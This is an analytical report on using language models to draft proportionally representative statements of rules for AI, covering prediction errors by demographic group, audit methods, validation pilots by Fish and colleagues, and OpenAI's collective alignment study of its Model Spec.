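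Each round depends on how the winning statement's score compares with the runner-up's, and on how the people just inside the winner's bloc compare with those just outside it. In a group of 100 with five statements, that cut-off is around twentieth place. People near the cut-off tend to have similar ratings, and GPT-4o's ordering mistakes were most common for ratings only one step apart, so its accuracy there is probably lower than 83.3%. An organiser can see from the predictions alone which rounds were close, and could ask some of the remaining participants to rate the top two statements in those rounds before going on.

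The error on the selected statements also needs to be measured separately. Fish and colleagues' accuracy figures come from five example statements that GPT-4o wrote before seeing any participant's answers. None of these was selected for having the highest predicted score, so the figures probably overstate accuracy on the statements that were. Asking participants to rate both the finished slate and the strongest rejected candidates would show how much the predictions overstated the slate's ratings and whether a better statement had been rejected.

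With real ratings, an organiser can check for complaints directly. For each losing statement and possible threshold, they count the participants who rate that statement at or above the threshold but rate their assigned statement below it. If any count reaches *n/k*, those participants have a valid complaint under that assignment.

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check along these lines. Participants would vote on each other's statements as well as on the slate, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement gave a bloc a valid complaint. Otherwise, the organiser could run the process again or choose a slate that satisfies BJR among the statements people had voted on. The result would then be as reliable as an ordinary vote on those statements, however bad the predictions were. But only accurate generative queries could give the organiser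 assurance about better statements that nobody wrote.

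## When predictions are worse for some groups

A low average error can hide a mistake that leaves a whole group without a statement it strongly supports. Suppose 100 participants need a slate of five statements, and the first four chosen suit 80 of them. The other 20 would all rate statement M at 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and a compromise at 3. The model correctly predicts their ratings of the compromise but predicts that each of them would rate M at only 2.5, so the compromise takes the last place. These 20 people have a valid complaint, because they make up a fifth of the participants and would all rate M higher than the compromise they were assigned.

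If the model is right about M for everyone else, its average error on M is 0.5, about half of GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 in Fish and colleagues' abortion survey. With ten candidate statements and no other mistakes, the model's average error over all 1,000 predictions would be 0.05.

Even a good method can predict 2.5. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi explain in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) that a method that minimises squared error predicts the average answer of people with the same profile. If half the people with profiles like those of the 20 would rate M at 5 and the other half at 0, the best prediction for each of them is 2.5. The four statistical methods of this kind that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues tested got average answers almost exactly right, but their predictions varied only about half as much as the real answers. Predictions for people with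 unusual opinions are therefore pulled towards the middle, which favours compromises.

A bloc can also lose its place because the model overrates its agreement with others. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that five of the bloc's 20 members would love the first statement. The process assigns that statement to them, which leaves five people who actually like it for a later round. The last round may then contain 15 supporters of M and five people who dislike M. M's score is the lowest rating among these 20 people, so M loses even if the model predicts every rating of M correctly.

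### Whose opinions models predict worse

Gudiño-Rosero tested how well six models predicted people's policy choices in Brazil. To compare two groups, he tuned each model on equal numbers of training examples from both. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated participants better than the rest. He also lists younger participants among those the models predicted better, but the difference was slight and appeared in only three models. Some results were better for men and others for women. The test had only 267 participants and used models from 2023 and 2024, which predicted each person's choices from demographic details alone.

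Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2023 that models came closest to the views of young, low-income moderates without a high-school education, according to Gudiño-Rosero. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) scores later models on the same collection of US survey questions, where 100 is a perfect match with a group's answers. Claude 3.5 scored 88.8 for people without a high-school diploma and 91.5 to 93.7 for the other education groups, while age made almost no difference. OLMo-2-7B, a much smaller model, did best for people without a diploma, scoring 69.2 against about 64 for the others. Which groups are predicted worse therefore depends on the model, so an organiser cannot take a list of such groups from the literature.

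In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models predict how thousands of survey respondents voted in three US presidential elections. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 each predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly and missed the overall Democratic share by 3.1 and 1.4 points, respectively. But both overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by about 14 points, while their estimates for Black voters were within a point. The Native American group had only 89 people, so the 14-point figure is imprecise. The errors for large groups were smaller but more consistent. In every election, Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overestimated it among women, making the predicted gender gap about three times its real size.

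Asking Claude repeatedly did not help, because it gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents. Adding up probabilities instead of best guesses, which can correct a total when a model is unsure, changed group errors by at most 1.5 points. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude only a person's gender, race or education, it assigned everyone in a group to the same candidate every time.

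*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) seems to contradict this. In that study of survey opinions, replacing a person's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error. The two results come from different models and tasks, and votes are more closely tied to well-known stereotypes than most opinions are. Both results suggest that a demographic profile is a poor basis for predicting what someone thinks, since a model may exaggerate it or nearly ignore it.

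Predictions are especially likely to misrepresent people who disagree with most of their own group. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had models answer policy questions as 640 invented Korean personas and compared the answers with national surveys. When the models answered the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents. On another version of the questions, the main model correctly predicted which way two demographic groups differed in 49 of 110 comparisons, and none of the six models was right in a majority. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, concludes from its own trials and other studies that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic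 ones and understate disagreement.

How closely a model matches public opinion also depends on country and language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models' answers with those of people in 66 countries, with 1 as a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. It matched China less closely than the United States, although it works well in Chinese. Asking the question in the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 tests. For China, the average score rose from 0.81 to 0.84.

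### What carries over to rules for AI

All of these results concern elections, national policy or general values, but two other studies are closer to a chatbot's rules. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) had an openly available OpenAI model predict how groups of people rated the safety of chatbot replies. The model's error grew steadily as the groups became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. It was also generally larger for rarer racial groups.

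D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used a 2024 survey on AI at work covering all 27 EU countries. Four language models received detailed profiles of more than 12,000 respondents and predicted their answers on a scale from 1 to 4. On general attitudes to AI, several models reproduced much of the real ranking of age and education groups. Attitudes to specific uses of AI, such as recruitment, monitoring and automated dismissal, were hardest to predict. All four models underestimated how favourable people were to these uses, by an average of 0.26 to 0.69 points. The correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.29 to 0.37, compared with 0.54 for the best statistical method trained on real answers. A slate built from such predictions could tilt towards strict rules because of this error.

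A proposed chatbot rule is also likely to be something pollsters have never asked about. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They wrote for Verasight, a survey company with an interest in the result. The pattern is still plausible, because a model's training data contains far more text about the president than about a new proposal.

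Most of this evidence comes from models that predicted views from a person's characteristics. Fish and colleagues give the model what each participant wrote about the topic, which should reduce stereotyping and help it identify people who disagree with their group. This approach may introduce a different inequality, because the model gets less usable information from participants who write little or use a language it handles badly.

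### Auditing the predictions by group

An audit compares predicted ratings with real ones that the model has not seen, separately for each group. The organiser should list the groups before looking at any errors. The list should include the demographic groups that matter to the topic, people who wrote in each language, and people who gave short answers. It should also include groups defined by opinion, for example by how participants rated the example statements, because people in a bloc may have nothing in common except their agreement. Checking only familiar groups can miss large errors. Qi and colleagues point out that a check limited to Black and Hispanic voters would have missed the largest error for any racial group in 2020.

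Checking more groups produces more false alarms. If the organiser flags a group whenever a 95% interval for its error excludes zero, about one in 20 groups will be flagged by chance. To account for this in finer subgroups, Qi and colleagues shuffle people's gender labels 1,000 times and check how large the worst error becomes by chance. Splitting racial groups by gender raised Claude's worst error to between 14 and 18 points, but in 2020 this was no more than shuffling produced. Choosing the groups beforehand also makes it harder for an organiser to deliberately distort the result by reporting only groups with flattering results.

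The number of people needed depends on how small an error matters. The table shows the approximate margin of error on either side of the measured figure. The margins are calculated for one rating, one pair of ratings or one vote per person, assuming that errors vary as much as GPT-4o's did in the abortion survey, that 83% of pairs are put in the right order, and that 15% of votes are predicted wrongly.

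| People asked in the group | Average error in rating (0 to 6 scale) | Share of pairs in the right order | Error in a group's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.42 | ±13 points | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±0.23 | ±7 points | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±0.16 | ±5 points | ±5 points |
| 400 | ±0.11 | ±4 points | ±4 points |

Qi and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 people. Thirty ratings would easily reveal the error of 2.5 on statement M, but they are too few to rule out serious errors for a group, because a vote-share error of 13.5 points, as large as Claude's for Native American voters in 2020, could still be mistaken for chance. In the example, the predictions for M and the compromise differed by only half a point. Reliably detecting an error of that size requires a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, or some 85 people, so 100 per group is a reasonable target. Adding people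 helps more than collecting extra ratings from the same person, because the model's errors about one person are probably related.

A group that is 5% of participants has 100 members only if 2,000 people take part. In a smaller consultation, the organiser can ask every member of the group. This leaves no sampling error, because BJR's guarantee covers only the people who took part.

The audit also has to measure the error on each leading statement separately. If the model is wrong only about M, averaging over ten statements would reduce the measured error for the 20 people from 2.5 to 0.25, and an audit with 30 people per group could easily miss an error of that size.

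An audit should check how well a model orders people within each group, as well as the size of its errors. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports results by group for a language model trained on a small pilot survey. The model's average error was 0.61 both for the 215 conservatives and for all 1,392 respondents, but the correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.17 for conservatives and 0.37 overall. Measuring only the size of errors would have missed this difference. The interval for the conservatives' correlation ran from 0.03 to 0.31, so the estimate is rough even with 215 people. The correlations for independents (0.29) and liberals (0.22) were also lower than the overall figure. The overall correlation is therefore probably higher partly because the model can tell political groups apart, which is easier than telling apart people within them.

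The average signed error shows whether the model's predictions for a group are too high or too low overall, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If ten members of a group would rate a statement at 5, ten would rate it at 0, and the model predicts 2.5 for all 20, the average signed error is zero. The average absolute error is 2.5, and the predictions don't distinguish the members who support the statement from those who don't. An organiser should report both averages for each group, along with the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order.

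### What the remedies cost

Prompts are easy to change, but the effects are hard to predict. When Qi and colleagues removed education from the profiles, Claude's largest error for an education group fell from 10.9 points to 3.9, while Llama's did not change significantly. Removing gender improved both models' predictions. Removing race made them worse, and Claude's estimate for Black voters went from nearly right to 18.5 points too low. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised Claude's error for Native Americans from 12.4 to 25.8 points. An organiser should test every change to the prompt against real answers.

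Recruiting more people from a poorly predicted group makes the audit more precise and provides more examples for tuning a model. It adds no information about the participants already there, so predictions about them may stay just as wrong. The extra recruits also distort the slate if they count in full. If a group makes up 20% of the public but 40 of the 120 participants, it can claim 1.67 of the five places instead of one. Each of the 40 should then count as half a person, or the extra recruits should only rate statements for the audit.

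When predictions are worse because people with similar profiles hold different views, more detailed interviews address the cause, but the questions need to be about the topic. Jang and colleagues found that four demographic facts reduced the average gap between personas and the public from 41 points to 30, and a full life story left it at 31. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a similar result by Peng and colleagues, who predicted 164 outcomes with an accuracy of 0.748 from detailed personas and 0.746 from 14 demographic variables. With no information about the person, the accuracy was still 0.734. Gudiño-Rosero's models, however, improved estimates of the group's preferences more when they had some of each participant's own choices than when they had only demographics. An extra five minutes of a participant's time is probably better spent on a second open question about the rule than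 on biography.

Prediction-powered inference uses a limited number of real ratings to correct a large number of predicted ones. Its simplest form for an average rating is:

corrected average = average prediction for the whole group + average of (real rating − predicted rating) among the people asked

Suppose a group has 2,000 members and the model's predictions of their ratings for M average 2.6. The organiser asks 100 randomly chosen members to rate M. The model's predictions for them average 2.5, but their real ratings average 4.8. The organiser adds the difference, 2.3, to 2.6 and gets a corrected average of 4.9. This correction works no matter how bad the predictions are, as long as the people who answer are a random sample of the group. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) argues that synthetic answers cannot support conclusions about a population without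 such a correction. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), as few as 100 real answers reduced the bias in estimates for the population and for subgroups to 5% or less.

Each group needs its own correction. In the example with 20 people, the average error on M across all 100 participants is half a point. Adding half a point to everyone's prediction raises M only to 3 for the 20, which ties it with the compromise. Correcting the group separately raises M to 5.

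The method saves more real ratings when the predictions are better. If the organiser has many more predictions than real ratings and weights the predictions optimally, 100 real ratings are as precise as 100/(1 − *r*²) ratings without predictions, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and real ratings. A correlation of 0.8 makes them equivalent to about 278 ratings. The correlations of 0.29 to 0.37 that language models achieved on specific uses of AI at work give 109 to 116, and the 0.17 for conservatives in *Beyond the Mean* gives 103. Correction protects a badly predicted group from bias, but for the same precision the organiser needs nearly as many ratings from its members as without a model.

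The correction also applies only to averages and totals. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* notes that the guarantee covers the corrected estimates, not the generated answers. An organiser can use a corrected total to decide whether a statement has enough supporters for a place, but the process must also assign particular people to it. In the group where ten people would rate a statement at 5 and ten at 0, the correction is zero and the model still cannot distinguish the supporters from the rest.

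Asking people directly solves this, and it can take few ratings if the organiser asks only where the answers matter. Having all 100 participants rate the roughly 35 statements generated for an abortion slate would take 3,500 ratings. In the example, having the last 20 people rate M and the compromise takes 40, and their ratings decide the round correctly whatever the model predicted. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes a way to decide in advance where human answers are most useful. The method uses earlier surveys with both human and model answers to learn which kinds of question leave the largest errors after correction, then assigns more human respondents to those.

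The main drawback of asking people directly is the time it takes, since participants must still be available after the model has written the statements. If half of the 20 do not return, those who do may be the ones with the strongest opinions. For a consultation of a few hundred people, it seems best to keep participants online while the slate is built and have them rate the leading statements in every close round and in every group with poor audit results. With many thousands, the organiser can have about 100 people per group rate the leading statements, use their ratings to correct the totals, and question whole groups directly only when a contest is still too close to call.

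## Asking people whether the slate represents them

Real ratings in close rounds help an organiser build a better slate, but the organiser still needs to test the finished slate. Fish and colleagues ran two pilots, one on chatbot personalisation in November 2023 and one on abortion policy in August 2024. In each, they showed the slate to people who had not helped produce it.

### The validation procedure

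The organiser recruits a validation sample, a fresh group from the same population as the generation sample, whose opinions produced the slate. Everyone in the validation sample rates every statement on the slate. Software then assigns each person to one statement, with equal numbers per statement, to maximise the total of people's ratings for their assigned statements. The organiser reports these ratings. For 100 people and five statements, this takes only 500 ratings.

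Suppose four people rate statements X and Y from 0 to 6. The first gives them 6 and 2, the second 6 and 5, the third 6 and 3, and the fourth 1 and 3. Three people prefer X, but each statement can be assigned to only two people. Moving the first person to Y would lower that person's rating by four points, moving the third would lower it by three, and moving the second would lower it by one, so the second person goes to Y. The reported ratings are 6, 5, 6 and 3.

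The equal numbers serve the same purpose as in BJR. Without them, a slate that gave a large majority only one statement could still score perfectly.

An organiser can use the same ratings and assignment to look for violations of BJR. If one equal assignment has no valid complaints, the slate satisfies BJR, at least for the statements people have rated. A complaint under one assignment doesn't quite prove a violation, since another assignment might remove it.

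### Chatbot personalisation, November 2023

Fish and colleagues recruited two samples of 100 US residents on Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced them by age, sex and race. The generation sample read some background, considered three scenarios, answered four open questions and rated six example statements. Process 1 then produced this slate:

| Statement | Most important rule | Example |
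|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give users control over the extent of personalisation and the data they supply | A user tells a health chatbot their dietary preferences but withholds sensitive health data |
| 2 | Always let users choose whether the chatbot remembers their data | A user avoids unsolicited holiday suggestions by not having past trips stored |
| 3 | Put privacy and data security first | A health chatbot collects data only with explicit consent and guards against breaches |
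| 4 | Avoid false or misleading information | Accurate medical advice could save lives |
| 5 | Emphasise privacy and require consent for data collection | A health bot offers tailored care without violating privacy |

Four of the five statements concern privacy or user control, which surprised Fish and colleagues. To check whether the model had invented this emphasis, they labelled the generation sample's answers by hand. Privacy or data security came up in 61 answers, user control in 38, and at least one of the two in 72. By that count, the theme deserves 3.6 of the five statements, so four is reasonable. Truthfulness came up in 48 answers, but 32 of those also mentioned privacy or control. However, the count only measures what people mentioned, whereas every statement on the slate presents its rule as the most important one.

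In the validation sample, 75 people said their assigned statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". The other seven chose "somewhat" or lower. Nobody rated another statement on the slate higher than the one assigned to them.

A valid complaint would therefore have to involve a statement that isn't on the slate. The 75 people who chose the top rating can't join one, because no statement can score higher. A bloc of 20 would have to come from the other 25, and at least 13 of its members would already have a statement they rated "mostly", so all 20 would have to rate the new statement "perfectly". Fish and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but it looks unlikely, partly because the scale is short. Someone who has chosen the highest of five options can't show that another statement would suit them better.

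Fish and colleagues also take it as a good sign for proportionality that they could assign the same number of people to each statement and still give everyone a favourite. Ties may explain some of this. If someone gives three similar statements the same top rating, they can be assigned to any of them, which makes it easy to assign exactly 20 people to each statement. But participants often rated the four similar statements quite differently, so ties are probably not the whole explanation.

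### Abortion, August 2024

The second pilot used a seven-point scale, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6), and balanced its samples by gender and voting behaviour. Fish and colleagues removed six of the 110 submissions to the first survey, four because the writers had apparently used a language model and two for extremely low effort. In the validation survey they removed five for apparent language model use and two for extremely low effort. One participant had pasted in a notice about reaching the limit of GPT-4o's free plan.

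This time they also compared the slate with five statements that GPT-4o wrote after receiving all 100 participants' survey answers in a single prompt. The same validation sample rated these statements. The table compares the number of places each position got on each slate with the number of people in the generation sample whose favourite example statement expressed roughly that position.

| Position | People | Places on the Process 1 slate | Places on the single-prompt slate |
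|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly legal | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Legal early in pregnancy, restricted later | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal only in certain circumstances | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Illegal | 15 | 1 | 1 |

With the Process 1 slate, 84 of the 100 people in the validation sample said their statement captured their opinion "excellently" or "exceptionally", and the average rating was 5.31. With the single-prompt slate, 78 people said so, and the average rating was 5.15.

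Judging by the table, the single-prompt slate may have done slightly worse because its two statements in favour of broadly legal abortion have room for only 40 people. If the validation sample resembled the generation sample, about 20 more people with that view had to be assigned another statement, most likely the one allowing abortion up to a certain point in pregnancy. Many of them may have found that statement acceptable, which would explain why the gap is small. The prompt asked for five different beliefs that as many people as possible would agree with, but did not ask for proportional shares.

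High ratings are harder to get on abortion than on personalisation. The 20 people assigned to the statement that abortion should be illegal in most cases strongly disliked the three statements in favour of legal abortion, so no single text could have pleased everyone. But people in every group gave those three statements similar ratings, so a reader would learn as much from one of them with a note that it represents 60% of participants.

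### What the ratings leave open

Neither generation sample rated its slate. BJR's guarantee applies to those participants, while the validation sample shows whether the slate suits the wider public from which both groups came. The software assigns the validation participants to statements by their real ratings, so the pilots never tested whether the model was right about which generation participants to assign to which statement. If a slate does badly with the validation sample, the organiser cannot tell whether the model misjudged the generation sample or that sample was unusual. Asking both samples to rate the slate would help the organiser tell which, though Fish and colleagues point out that the ratings would not be strictly comparable, because the generation sample has spent much longer thinking about the topic.

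The same ratings were used to assign people to statements and to report how well those statements represented them. If people rated the five statements almost at random, with a 24% chance of choosing "perfectly" each time, about 75% of them would still give that rating to at least one statement, and the software would try to assign them to it. Real ratings are not random, but some of the 75 "perfectly" answers in the first pilot must come from picking the best of five. An organiser can reduce this effect by asking people to rate the statements again a few days later, using the first ratings to assign people and the second to report the result.

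A comparison slate is another way to deal with this problem, because both slates benefit equally from the assignment. The first pilot had no comparison slate, and one example shows why it needed one. Before GPT-4 was given any participant's answers, it wrote a statement that chatbots should always offer an opt-out from personalisation. In the generation sample, 49 people said the statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", and only three chose "poorly" or "not at all". A slate written without the participants' answers might therefore have scored quite well too.

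Agreeable wording probably contributes to such scores. The survey asked participants to emphasise rules that other people might not have thought of or might not agree with, yet few people would oppose any rule on the finished slate. Statement 4, a rule against false or misleading information, is the clearest example. One survey scenario asked whether a chatbot should deliver distressing information more gently to a user with depression, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that statement 4 does not settle this. Someone who wants a gentle chatbot and someone who wants a blunt one could both rate the statement "perfectly", and a developer would still not know what to do.

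The gap between 84 and 78 in the abortion pilot could easily be noise. The same people rated both slates, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many of them gave a top-two rating to only one slate, and which slate it was. If six people gave one only to the Process 1 slate and nobody gave one only to the other, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the split was eleven to five, it would occur about 21% of the time. The 0.16 difference in average rating is equivalent to 16 people each moving up one step. Fish and colleagues' process may well be better than a single prompt, but 100 people are too few to show it when both slates score this high.

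### Searching for objecting groups

Average ratings can hide a group that would have preferred something else, so Fish and colleagues also looked for the largest group with a shared objection. In the abortion pilot, this group had five members for the Process 1 slate and nine for the single-prompt slate. A violation of BJR would take 20.

A participant counts as objecting only at thresholds above their rating of their own statement and no higher than their rating of the rival. Suppose five people have these ratings:

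| Person | Own statement | Rival statement | Thresholds at which they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | none |

Four of the five people prefer the rival, but no more than two of them object at any one threshold, so the largest objecting group has two members. The five and the nine in the abortion pilot are likewise the sizes of the largest groups that could object together. The number of people who liked some other statement better may be considerably larger.

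Sampling error is a smaller problem here than in the comparison of averages. If 20% of the public would join an objection based on a particular statement, only about 1 in 400 random samples of 100 people would include nine or fewer of them. So both slates almost certainly satisfy the public's claims for the statements searched. But if a hastily written slate passes by as wide a margin as a careful one, the test is too easy to distinguish them.

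The search also covers only statements that people have rated, so it cannot rule out a bloc around some other position. Fish and colleagues think a bloc is unlikely to form around the about eight participants who wanted abortion to be legal only in the first trimester, because agreement with that position has little to do with agreement with the other example statements.

### "Trust, but verify"

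For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues would require a search for rival statements before the slate is adopted, a step they call "trust, but verify". Participants rate the slate along with the statements they wrote themselves, which serve as possible rivals.

The survey *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* describes online deliberation as a loop in which a platform collects ideas and then people's attitudes towards them. A generated slate introduces new ideas after participants have finished giving their views, so the vote is needed to collect their attitudes towards those ideas.

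If a slate fails, the organiser can continue the consultation by running Process 1 on the statements people have rated, using the real ratings. The generated statements can stay on the list, so a slate with one bad statement may lose only that one. An organiser who thinks large groups should be able to claim several places could instead use the rule Kraiczy and colleagues call the Reward Expanding Approvals Rule, which also uses people's ratings of existing candidates.

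The first difficulty is the number of ratings. With 100 participants and a slate of five generated statements, each person has 105 texts to rate, which takes about 26 minutes at 15 seconds each. With 10,000 participants nobody can rate everything, but the organiser can show each participant's statement to 100 randomly chosen people. Each person then rates about 100 statements plus the slate, however large the consultation is.

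Having a random subset of participants rate each statement makes the verdict less certain. If exactly 20% of all participants would object to the slate in favour of some statement, the number of objectors among its 100 raters will usually fall between 12 and 28. To catch 95% of such cases, the organiser has to treat 14 or more objectors as a warning. But a statement for which only 10% would object, which is not a violation, will also produce 14 or more about one time in eight. Thousands of statements are bound to produce some false alarms, so it makes sense to show the suspicious ones to more people before rejecting the slate.

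Someone also has to decide which statements each person sees. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that whoever makes this choice holds a large share of the power in any vote with more submissions than people will read. If a learned ranking system chooses the statements, participants who suspect it of hiding their side's arguments cannot prove it. They propose that a binding process should select statements only by a published rule whose results anyone can recompute from public records.

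In some 17,000 simulated runs, such a rule showed voters nearly as wide a range of reasons as any method could have, falling short by about 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. When every submission contained reasons, choosing at random covered the range just as well. The runs used simulated voters and only two propositions, so they are weak evidence of how people would react. For a verification vote, random selection seems the natural choice anyway, because the estimate of how many people object depends on it, and publishing the random seed would let anyone check the selection. The simulations also showed large differences between early and late voters, because early voters had fewer submissions to choose from. An organiser can avoid this by closing submissions before the vote opens.

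A more basic limit is that the vote can reveal only objections based on statements somebody wrote. Suppose 20 participants would all rate a compromise at 5, but each wrote only their own position, which the others rate at 3. If the slate also gives each of them a statement they rate at 3, no participant's statement will unite them against it, and it passes. This is a serious gap because the language model was used to find common ground that nobody had written down. The organiser can narrow it by adding stronger rivals to the ballot, such as the best rejected candidates and a slate from a different model. In the abortion pilot, a simple prompt was enough to supply five more rivals.

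A slate can also pass with low ratings. Even if everyone rates it at 2, it will pass if nothing else on the ballot would please a whole bloc. An organiser should therefore publish the ratings together with the verdict.

### Audits of real deliberations

Researchers have begun to run similar searches on deliberations held for other purposes. In citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, participants propose questions for a panel of experts, who have time to answer only a few. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) tests how well the chosen questions represent everyone's interests, using justified representation (JR), which does not require equal shares. That seems right for questions, because one good answer can serve any number of listeners.

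Their fastest algorithm audits a slate of questions in a number of steps proportional to *m* × *n* × log *n*, where *m* is the number of proposed questions and *n* the number of participants. With 1,000 of each, this takes around ten million steps, which a computer can do almost at once. The hard part is obtaining a rating for every participant and question. If a model estimates the ratings, its errors carry over into the audit.

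*Question the Questions* applies the audit to past deliberations and compares the questions a moderator put to the experts, a selection of participants' own questions made by mathematical optimisation, and summary questions written by language models. De and colleagues conclude that the models show promise but have limitations. They have added the audit to an online platform that has hosted hundreds of deliberations, so organisers could check a selection while there is still time to change it before the experts arrive.

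Requiring a slate to be representative may also lower its quality on other measures less than organisers fear. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) considers platforms that rank comments by qualities such as civility, and adds the condition that the top comments satisfy JR. On Remesh comments about campus protests, the condition made the selection significantly more representative without lowering the other measures of quality. The paper's theory gives a reason to expect this when opinions fall into a few clusters, because an organiser can usually find a civil comment from each one. Opinions on AI rules may be more scattered, in which case the condition could lower quality more.

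## From general principles to specific AI behaviour

People can rate a rule highly and still object to what a chatbot does under it. Four of the five statements on Fish and colleagues' personalisation slate concerned privacy or user control. Endorsing all four doesn't settle whether a chatbot should extract names and phone numbers from an alumni directory that a user uploads. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which specifies how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, allows this because the user already has the information. Its rules also have the model give out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. People who care about privacy might decide these cases differently.

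BJR cannot detect this kind of disagreement. Suppose six participants need a slate of two statements, and all six rate "Protect people's privacy" at 6, the top of the scale. Three want the chatbot to refuse the directory request, and the other three want it to comply. Each group of three is large enough to be a bloc, but neither has a valid complaint, because nobody can rate another statement above 6. If everyone gives a statement the top rating because they read their own view into it, BJR therefore allows no complaint, even if they would disagree about its results.

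In a chatbot, the model applies the rules to each request. A developer can start from rules that people endorse and work out what they imply for particular cases, but then whoever applies the rules makes many of the real decisions. The developer can also collect people's judgments of particular cases and look for rules that explain them. This shows what people want in those cases, but several rules may fit the same judgments and give different answers to the next request.

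OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the specification to a constitution that also needs case law. OpenAI supplements its rules with short examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, often to requests close to a boundary. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

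### Comparing the specification with people's choices

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a study that year in which OpenAI checked its specification against about 1,000 people's judgments of cases. The participants lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions earlier pilots of similar size.

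OpenAI showed participants prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. One of these, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, asks for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini and allows explicit language. Each prompt came with four responses, one written by GPT-4o and three that OpenAI generated to cover different realistic opinions on how to answer. Without reading the specification, participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made grading criteria and wrote their own. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts.

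OpenAI then built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that received the specification and ranked the same responses by how well they followed it. When GPT-5 Thinking was the ranker, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

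Participants can confirm or correct the predictions in generative social choice, but not the ranker's output, because the ranker estimates what a document implies. The people who wrote the document can judge that output, and OpenAI consulted them during its internal review, but they could not check the hundreds of thousands of rankings the study needed. The 80% figure therefore reflects both how far people agree with the rules and how faithfully the ranker applies them.

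### How much agreement to expect by chance

OpenAI does not define what counts as agreement. Four responses make six pairs, and 80% agreement most likely means that the participant and the ranker put an average of 4.8 of those pairs in the same order. Random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs. If agreement means choosing the same favourite, random rankings would agree 25% of the time, and if it means putting all four responses in the same order, they would agree about 4% of the time.

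Even for pairs, 50% may be too low a baseline. Suppose one response is so poor that everyone ranks it last, and both the participant and the ranker order the other three at random. The three pairs that include the poor response always match, and half of the others match on average, so expected agreement is 75%. OpenAI's attempt to cover realistic opinions should have made such responses less common, but it may not have removed them.

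Disagreement among participants also limits how high the score can go. If 80% of people prefer the same response in each pair, no ranker can agree with them more than 80% of the time on average. A score of 80% would then mean that the ranker always sided with the majority, whereas if participants were nearly unanimous, it would mean that the ranker often sided against them. Anyone reporting such a score should also report how often two participants agree.

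OpenAI had also trained the ranker beforehand on data about human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the rules. It may agree with people partly because of that training, regardless of what the specification contains. A simple control would be to run the ranker without the specification, or with one rule reversed. If agreement barely fell, the 80% agreement would be weak evidence that people accept the rules.

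### Turning disagreements into proposed rules

OpenAI tried two ways of deriving changes to the specification from the cases where people and the ranker disagreed most.

In the automated method, a reasoning model examined the rankings and explanations and proposed changes to the specification. The ranker then ranked the responses again under each changed specification, and OpenAI kept the proposals that raised agreement with participants. One version gave the reasoning model large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, while another gave it one conversation at a time to consider subtler points. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

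In the other method, a researcher reviewed the participants' preferences as a whole and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or did not address it. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read all the responses in a much larger consultation.

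In the automated method, a new wording of a rule can raise agreement just by correcting the ranker's misreading of the old wording, a mistake another model may not have made. Better proposals would not remove this weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that the results can change with the underlying model.

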